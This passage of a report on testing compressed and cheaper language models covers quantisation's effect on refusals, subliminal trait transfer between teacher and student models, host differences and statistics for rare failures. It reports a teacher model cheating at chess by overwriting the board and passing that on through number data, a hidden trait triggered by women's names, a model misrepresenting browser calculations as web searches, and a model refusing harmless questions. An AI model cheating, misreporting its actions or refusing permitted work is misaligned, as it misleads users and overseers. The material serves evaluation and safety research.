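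The retrieval test covered 26 languages. Four-bit quantization lowered English scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points, depending on the method. One four-bit method, BNB-nf4, lowered scores by 14 points in other widely written languages and by 8.4 points in languages with little written material. Eight-bit quantization lowered scores by no more than 1.3 points in any group of languages.

Other experiments found no special penalty outside English. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, studied GGUF compression, which often uses a mostly English sample text to decide which weights matter, and found no significant harm to other languages. *OWL* (2025), which tested how well models recall passages from novels in several languages, found that Llama-3.1-8B was stable under quantisation and that lower precision did not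 always cause a greater loss. These results are compatible with Mekala's, since the large multilingual losses appeared on very long inputs and mostly with one method. The risk is therefore much lower for a company that answers short emails in Spanish than for one that searches long Spanish contracts.

### Restoring safety after compression

Researchers can repair much of the damage quantisation does to refusals, at least in older models. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the original and quantised models answer the same prompts, then trained the quantised model to prefer the original's answers, changing only the weights that mattered most for safety. Quantising Llama-2-7B to four bits had raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.3% to 42.2%. The repair cut the rate to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on one graphics processor. More conventional preference training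 did about as well but took roughly three times as long. At two bits, the repaired model still complied with 12.4% of harmful requests.

In the same experiments, Llama-2-7B compressed with one 4-bit method complied with 18.5% of harmful requests when the sample text for calibration was ten ordinary conversations, and with 77.4% when it was ten harmful ones. Someone who downloads a ready-made compressed model usually can't tell what text its maker used for calibration.

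It is also possible to protect safety during quantisation itself. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, adjusted the compression to keep the model close to its safety-trained version and away from the raw version that existed before safety training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench originally, 57.5 with the best standard method and 60.1 with theirs, so they recovered about half of the loss. (*Q-realign* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the model's internal activity to keep harmful and harmless requests apart.)

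However, SafetyBench is a poor test of refusals. It asks multiple-choice questions about safety, and Kharinaev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.9 on it both before and after its tendency to refuse was removed. Human raters judged 90.6% of the model's replies safe before the removal and 58.7% after. Wee's method may protect refusals too, but the SafetyBench score can't show whether it does.

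### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model can pick up more from its teacher than anyone meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues discovered a striking case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
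3. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student that never saw the instruction trains on the remaining sequences, and the researchers ask for its favourite animal.

The student often answers that it is the cat. In Cloud's experiments the preference generally transferred only if teacher and student started from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. The teacher's parameters are the shared starting point plus a small change Δ. On a given input, Δ shifts the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in output. Training the student to match that output moves its parameters by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this move and Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it,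 even if the input has nothing to do with cats. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises the theorem as a guarantee that holds for any training data, provided the two models share a starting point and the student learns in small enough steps.

More worrying traits than a love of cats can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that cheated at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the untrained model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's, though it had seen neither names nor French in training. Dubiński and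 colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer can happen, and didn't try to establish how common it is.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it when they trained a small add-on to the student, a common technique called LoRA, but only for some add-on sizes. It disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when training all the weights of a very small model, so the effect can't be purely a product of LoRA.

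Tang and colleagues also found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait without sharing its base model, although the effect is much smaller. In runs where the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control model did, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 points when they had different architectures. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on a Qwen teacher's numbers, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent. Ordinary text seems to carry traits between model families more readily than numbers do.

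A developer who distils a large model into a smaller one usually starts the student from different parameters, which weakens the transfer of faults through data that contains no examples of them. This transfer is more likely when a company prunes a model and retrains it on the original's answers, or trains a new version of a model on text from the old one. In those cases, removing every example of a fault from the training data may not remove the fault. The amount of data also matters. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a hidden trait showed up much more strongly after 60,000 examples than after 10,000.

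A test can also miss an inherited trait if it is run with different settings from those used in deployment. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a liking for owls down ten generations of models, each trained on numbers produced by the previous one. Owls appeared in 55.6% of the first generation's answers and 21.1% of the tenth's. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still showed the trait. A customer who tested that model without the prompt and then deployed it with the prompt would have seen owls in its answers after a test that showed none.

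### The same model from different hosts

Tests need to run on the exact version the customer will deploy, with the same compressed file, serving software, system prompt and reasoning effort. Developers sometimes change the reasoning effort without changing the model, as Anthropic did in its coding tool, Claude Code. If the original is still available, the customer should give both versions the same tasks and count the regressions separately from the gains.

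An open-weight model's name doesn't identify the exact version being served, because many companies host the same model and each decides how to run it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a sample of a host's replies with a sample from the published model. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 services offering four Llama models and found that 11 gave detectably different replies from the weights Meta had released. Benchmark results for the published weights therefore didn't strictly apply to those 11 services, though their replies weren't necessarily worse, and the test doesn't show why they differed.

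An ordinary software fault can make the same model behave differently on different hosts. In August 2025, Willison described how one host of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model, gpt-oss-120b, was running old software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. The host fixed the fault, but any evaluation a customer had already run there at "high" had tested the medium setting. *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation* (Liang, 2025) reports that an OpenAI employee confirmed that performance and correctness varied somewhat between hosts.

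Differences between hosts can also cancel the saving. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared hosts of compressed models and found that some cost more per answer despite a lower price per token, partly because a few runaway replies used far more tokens than normal. Nvidia's published results for a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did not reveal such a problem. The largest drop on any benchmark was 0.81 points, and three of the five scores went up. A customer choosing between hosts should therefore compare the cost of finished tasks, including the occasional very long ones.

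## How many tests does it take to rule out a rare failure?

A customer can test the exact version it will deploy and still miss a failure because it ran too few trials. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

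p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no recorded complications. The table applies it to a model that handles 10 million requests a day.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
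|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 2.1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/n is slightly too high for very short tests.)

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a run with no failures is also quite likely when the rate is high enough to matter. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At 10 million requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day.

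A single failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. If the developer fixes the fault and reruns the same prompts, a clean result mainly shows that the fix works on those prompts, so the tester needs new prompts to establish a new bound.

The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It multiplies the observed failure rate by the success rate, so a failure rate of zero gives a margin of zero. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning on, refused 0.00% of harmless requests, "± 0.00%". If the test had 3,000 requests, the upper bound on the refusal rate would be 0.1% by the rule of three.

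The upper bound is useful for limiting a risk but misleading as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use 95% bounds to be cautious can make mistakes when they base later decisions on them. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after n clean trials is about 1/n, a third of the bound. A customer who used 3/n in the break-even calculation would therefore overstate the expected losses threefold. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1/(2n). After 3,000 clean trials, a customer with 10 million requests a day would expect about 3,300 failures a day under the first assumption and 1,700 under the second.

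Real knowledge about similar models helps more than either. Suppose a customer expects a failure rate of one in 10,000 and gives that expectation as much weight as 10,000 trials. After 3,000 clean trials, the estimate falls only to about one in 13,000. The customer is still relying mostly on past experience, which is risky unless the candidate resembles the earlier models.

### Showing that the candidate is no worse

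Almost all incumbents fail sometimes, so a customer usually wants to know whether the candidate fails more often. Developers often answer that they found no significant difference. This is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because in a significance test the two models are presumed equal unless there is strong evidence that they differ. A short test rarely produces strong evidence, so the less developers test, the more likely they are to find no significant difference.

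*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an invented example in which two models are tested on 164 programming problems. One scores 3.1 percentage points below the other, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2 points worse to 1.0 point better. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a customer who treated the models as equal might be accepting a loss of seven points.

A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. The customer first chooses a margin, δ, the largest increase in failures it would accept. It then assumes that the candidate is worse by at least δ and looks for evidence against that. The candidate passes if

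d̂ + 1.645 × SE < δ

where d̂ is the observed increase in the failure rate and SE is its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance from one test to another. The 1.645 gives a candidate that is worse by exactly δ only a 5% chance of passing. The customer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, since almost any candidate can pass with a margin chosen afterwards.

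If both models have the same true failure rate p, the number of trials each one needs is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

The 0.842 gives an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. At a failure rate of 1% and a margin of half a point, each model needs about 4,900 trials. At 0.1% and a margin of 0.04 points, the one failure in 2,500 that the break-even sum allowed, each needs about 77,000. (Miller's version of the formula looks for a difference in either direction, so it uses 1.96 in place of 1.645.)

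These numbers assume that the candidate is as good as the incumbent. If it is worse by a quarter of a point, still within the half-point margin, the test needs about 22,000 trials per model for an 80% chance of passing. If it is better by a quarter of a point, about 1,900 are enough. A customer with a small budget can therefore confirm a clear improvement but will struggle to confirm that the two models are equally good.

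At the prices and token counts used earlier, running 77,000 tasks costs about $1,600 on Sonnet 5.5 and about $80 on Haiku 5.5. Grading the 154,000 answers costs far more, $77,000 if a person paid $30 an hour spends a minute on each. At a saving of two cents per task, the customer would need to run almost four million tasks to recover the grading cost.

An automatic grader is cheaper, but its mistakes can outnumber the real failures. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers, the apparent failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the test needs about 460,000 trials per model. A sensible compromise is to have people check only the flagged answers, about 460 for each model in a test of 77,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the failures the grader missed.

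### Using the same test items

Giving both models the same items usually reduces the number of trials, because some items are hard for both. The items where both succeed or both fail cancel out, leaving only the flips. If f is the share of items that flip and the two models are equally good, the formula becomes

n = 6.18 × f ÷ δ²

where 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842. Two models that each fail on 1% of items, independently of each other, disagree on about 2% of them. If they share half of their failures, they disagree on only 1%, and the number of items falls from 4,900 to about 2,500. In the harder case, with a margin of 0.04 points, it falls from 77,000 to about 39,000.

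The same formula explains why it is hard to show that a compressed model is good enough on difficult tasks. In the earlier example, 8% of the compressed model's answers flipped, though its total score didn't change. At that rate, confirming that the model is less than half a point worse than the original takes about 20,000 items. If the two models score equally on 1,000 items, the compressed one could still be more than a point worse.

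Current models also give different answers when asked the same question again. Asking each question several times averages out that variation. In one of Miller's calculations, asking 198 questions ten times each instead of once cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less, because the result still depends on which 198 questions the tester picked. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and the test no longer measures what users will see.

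Related items have the opposite effect to pairing. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller used Anthropic models to measure the size of this effect.

| Test | Questions | Independent groups | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 times |
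| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a standard error 3.05 times larger means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. Safety tests often have the same structure. A developer might write 100 scenarios and make 30 versions of each, for a total of 3,000 prompts. If all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent prompts would give.

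### Two results for Haiku 4.5

The first result is Anthropic's finding, mentioned earlier, that Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 3.5 did not differ significantly on harmful requests. In default mode, without extended reasoning, Haiku 4.5 gave harmless answers 99.40% of the time (± 0.29) and Haiku 3.5 did so 99.72% of the time (± 0.20). Assume that the ± figures are 95% margins and that the samples are independent. The failure rate then rose by 0.32 points, from 0.28% to 0.60%, with a margin of

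√(0.29² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.35 points.

The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.03 points to a rise of 0.67. Anthropic's statement is correct, since the interval just includes zero. But the results are also compatible with a failure rate of 0.95%, more than three times that of Haiku 3.5. (If the ± figures were standard errors instead, the rise could be as large as one point.)

Haiku 4.5 would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of half a percentage point, because the one-sided upper bound on the increase in its failure rate is 0.62 points. The evaluation's margins of error imply about 2,700 answers per model. With that many answers, Haiku 4.5 would have passed about 97% of the time if both models had a true failure rate of 0.28%, so the result is some evidence that failures really did increase. If both models answered the same prompts, Anthropic could estimate the increase more precisely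 by counting the prompts on which only one of them failed.

Deployers also have to weigh the change against a much larger improvement. Haiku 3.5 refused 4.26% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, while Haiku 4.5 refused 0.04% in the same mode. Many customers would accept a few more lapses for that improvement, but someone deploying the model without weapons filters might not.

The second result is Haiku 4.5's score on the hard software problems, 36.6% of 45, against a threshold of 50%. The 95% margin on a single run of 45 independent problems is

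1.96 × √(0.366 × 0.634 ÷ 45) ≈ 14 points,

so the interval extends to 50.7%, just over the threshold. A one-sided 95% bound is 48.4%, just under it. Anthropic averaged the score over several runs, which makes the true margin somewhat smaller, but averaging doesn't remove the luck involved in choosing those 45 problems.

That luck matters because Anthropic was using the 45 problems as a sample to judge broader engineering ability. Haiku 4.5 was probably below the threshold, but not by much. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is even less precise. The two scores were only 0.1 points apart, but the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points if the results were independent. The models attempted largely the same problems, so a paired comparison would narrow that margin.

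### Looking for rarer failures

OpenAI has run some of the largest published tests on realistic requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had new models write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then compared the results with the models' behaviour after release. They also searched a sample of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour, and calculated that this search should find any kind that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies.

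The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower for the same sample. Williams and colleagues set theirs higher because they assumed the search might miss a new behaviour until it appeared ten times, and because they wanted to cover up to ten new behaviours at once. At 10 million replies a day, a behaviour at their limit would occur 286 times daily. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

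In samples this large, chance may no longer be the main source of error. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a web search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a larger sample would not have removed.

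Adversarial search is a quicker way to find a rare failure. People or programs keep changing a prompt until the model misbehaves. A success proves that the failure is possible and gives the developer an example to fix, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. The rule of three doesn't apply to an unsuccessful search, because the attempts aren't a random sample. For deliberate misuse, though, whether a failure is possible often matters more than how common it is, because attackers also search for failures.

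Testers can oversample risky inputs and still estimate how often a failure would occur in real use. They divide real requests into groups, test the risky ones more heavily, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. Suppose 1% of requests ask an agent to delete something. If 3,000 of those requests produce no failures, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is 0.1%, so its failures affect at most 0.001% of all requests. Random sampling would need 300,000 requests for the same assurance. However, this bound doesn't cover the other 99% of requests. Unless the customer has good reason to think those requests can't trigger the failure, it has to test them as well, and the ordinary rule applies to those tests.

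Testers can also oversample risky outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed why one reply per prompt is not enough. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they first generated one reply by choosing the model's most likely word at each step, then drew 10,000 random replies. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

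| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second, so the extra replies could help a customer choose between them. But some of the increase may be false alarms. Another model judged the replies, and a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless.

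Drawing 10,000 replies per request is slow, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to weaken its refusals, sampled replies from the altered version, and corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model writes it, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate a risk of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

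Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A clean result on one wording is therefore poor evidence about a request in general. (It also means that rewordings are less redundant than the worst case for related test items assumes.)

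The method needs access to the model's parameters, so a customer who rents a closed model can't use it. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples, which were too few to confirm the lowest estimates, some of them a few in a trillion.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method relies on the fact that prompts without a visible failure still differ in how close they come to one. It has five steps:

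1. Take a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will get in use.
2. Estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the bad behaviour, even if it is tiny.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
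5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The far tails of many kinds of distribution approach a shape that step 4 turns into a straight line.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have failure probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. As prompts become ten times rarer, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, each further factor of ten reduces the remaining exponent by a third. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a failure probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. The developer could therefore expect a serious weakness without having seen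 a single failure.

The main experiments used prompts that another model wrote to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some misses must have been very large, because the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

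The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. That is good for a forecast, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so a developer using the forecast to approve a model should add a generous safety margin.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement of which household products produce chlorine gas. That is quick to calculate, but the result excludes every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

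The method also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption, and so do customers who find new uses for a cheaper model. The fitted line may not predict a failure with a very specific trigger, such as a particular date format, because no prompt in the sample comes close to that trigger. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but a popular model may receive a million times as many requests as a typical test contains.

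Later work has dealt with some of these problems. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of any harmful reply, rather than of one fixed sentence, and used the estimates to predict the worst cases in a separate set of prompts. The predictions were close, but both sets came from randomly splitting rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the second set contained few new subjects.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presented RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's replies. It starts with 1,000 artificial prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme behaviour, and makes 900 variations that produce behaviour at least as extreme as the mildest of those 100. It repeats this until enough replies cross the chosen limit. Each round narrows the search to the most extreme tenth, so if a third of the replies cross the limit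 after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × ⅓, or about one in 3,000.

Eshra and colleagues found roughly that rate for replies of 20,000 tokens or more from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. Their estimate used 3,700 prompts, which would have produced only one or two such replies by direct sampling. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, they estimated a rate of one in 76. Replies this long can cancel out the savings from a cheap model.

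But each artificial prompt is a string of 40 fragments of words that hardly resembles a real request. Generating the prompts with a different model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in use. A customer could run its current model and a candidate on the same strings to see which is more prone to runaway replies on strange input. It would still need a sample of its own users' requests to find out how often they would trigger such replies.

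## Do short tests predict behaviour on long tasks?

An agent can have a very low failure rate per request and still fail most of its long jobs. Moving a company's records to a new database may take hundreds of steps, each building on the ones before, so one bad step can ruin the result. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of finishing a job of t steps is pᵗ. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right finishes 61% of 100-step jobs, while one that gets 99% right finishes 37%.

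A short test could easily miss that difference. On 1,000 separate steps, the better model would make about five mistakes and the worse one about ten, but two equally good models would fairly often differ by that much by chance.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the longest job that a model can finish with a chosen success rate s:

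t = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |

Sinha and colleagues concluded from this that small gains in accuracy bring large gains in the length of job a model can do. It also means that if a customer moves to a cheaper model with twice the error rate, the length halves. Like METR, they usually quote the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is a poor guide to routine work. A model that finishes half of its 69-step jobs can reach 90% success only on jobs of about ten steps, and 99% only on jobs of one step.

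Long tests are needed because real agents sometimes repair their mistakes, and their accuracy changes during a job. The formula assumes that neither happens. If it were exactly right, testers could measure p on 10,000 separate steps and calculate the success rate for whole jobs, which would be slightly more precise than running 100 jobs of 100 steps.

### Mistakes that models repair and mistakes that they repeat

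A test of single steps can favour the wrong model for long jobs, because it measures how often a model errs but not how often it repairs its mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line, for example, often sees the program crash and fixes it. If a model errs on a share e of steps and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any damage, its effective error rate is e × (1 − r). A candidate that errs on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of its mistakes finishes 82% of 100-step jobs. An incumbent that errs on 0.5% of steps and repairs nothing finishes 61%, yet the single-step test would favour it. The value of r depends on the job, since a crash is much easier to notice than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

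Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task simple enough to rule out planning and knowledge as the difficulty. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested seven open models, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion), and told them to answer without reasoning first.

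All but the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first step right almost every time, so a one-step test would have rated the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models as equals. But the larger models lasted much longer when the task continued over more turns. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, more than half of its runs would have been free of mistakes through turn 68.

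Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so far to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and open models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But those very large models also became less accurate as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

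Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. For models that didn't reason, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers only partly worked. Reasoning also let models do more in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore see the same results on short tests but much worse results on long tasks.

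The task is artificial (a few lines of code would do it perfectly), and the models are more than a year old. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on three more realistic agent benchmarks. How much self-conditioning harms a customer depends on the work. If a single mistake ruins the job, later mistakes don't raise the failure rate. In a job such as entering 1,000 invoices, a few mistakes may be tolerable, but a steadily growing number is not.

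### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers often run a model several times on the same problem. They can then report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A model that succeeds 80% of the time, independently on each try, has a pass@4 of 99.8% and a pass^4 of 41%.

The generous measure, which counts a task as passed if any try succeeds, suits tests of dangerous ability, such as Haiku 4.5's security challenges, and work where a good set of software tests can identify the successful try. A customer whose agent pays each supplier once, with nobody checking, needs the strict measure, which requires every try to succeed.

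*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the strict measure to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related questions. Eighteen models answered each question six times, and the paper estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

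Inconsistency lowers the estimate sharply. Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. Of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers, only five leave out the wrong one, so the question's pass^4 is 33%. Its pass@4 is 100% because every set of four includes a correct answer.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The table shows how the current OpenAI and Anthropic models did at the highest effort tested.

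| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Sol scores half a point below Astra on one try and 5.5 points below when a model has to be right every time, although the margins of error on the stricter scores are about five points each way. Haiku 5.5 scores 10 points below Fable 5.2 on one try and 32 points below on the stricter measure. Larger models don't always score higher. Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly above the larger Opus 5.5, largely because Opus 5.5 refused some harmless questions, and refusals count as failures.

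These figures also show how misleading the compounding formula can be. If Haiku 5.5 had an independent 83.6% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right about 6% of the time (0.836¹⁶ ≈ 0.06). The actual figure was 41.6%, because its failures were concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all the models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

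A customer can deal with the consistent failures fairly cheaply by running each kind of job once to find them, then having a router send those jobs to the larger model. The intermittent failures appear only when testers repeat the same job. Running a cheap model several times and taking the majority answer can't fix them on questions that the model usually gets wrong. When Sinha and colleagues tried voting on the running-total task, it extended the models' runs only marginally.

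Some of the small models' errors would cause particular trouble in the middle of a long task. Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers, and found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while following a simple text procedure. The smallest models made 111 of these errors, including 48 by Luna and nine by Haiku 5.5. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the right result but wrote down a different one, and an agent would normally start its next step from the written answer.

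Reasoning effort changed the results as much as the choice of model did. Sonnet 5.5 fell from 67.6% at maximum effort to 35.3% at low effort, while Opus 5.5 fell only from 63.0% to 61.1%. Sol at its highest effort (86.9%) was more consistent than Astra at low effort (74.3%). Google's Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both settings.

The exam overstates how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent they were. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so the failures are less of a concern for a customer whose work is all text. Each question takes a single reply, so the exam tests consistency on short tasks.

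*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variation as a fault even when average performance is acceptable. Kelly and colleagues report that the paper found agents' consistency from run to run and their robustness to small changes in the task had improved more slowly than their average accuracy. A candidate that matches the incumbent's average score may therefore still be less predictable.

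### Checking long work before a switch

Developers publish some comparisons of small and large models on substantial work. On GDPval-AA, an office-work benchmark, Haiku 5.5 has a rating of 1,620, and Anthropic reports 1,840 for Sonnet 5.5. The ratings work like those in chess, so Sonnet 5.5's work should win about 78% of direct comparisons. The gap is similar on AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, at 1,578 to 1,824. These results fit Anthropic's recommendation to use Haiku 5.5 for quick, repetitive requests and as a helper to a larger model on coding work. But the ratings compare finished work, and a customer also needs to know how a model behaves while doing it.

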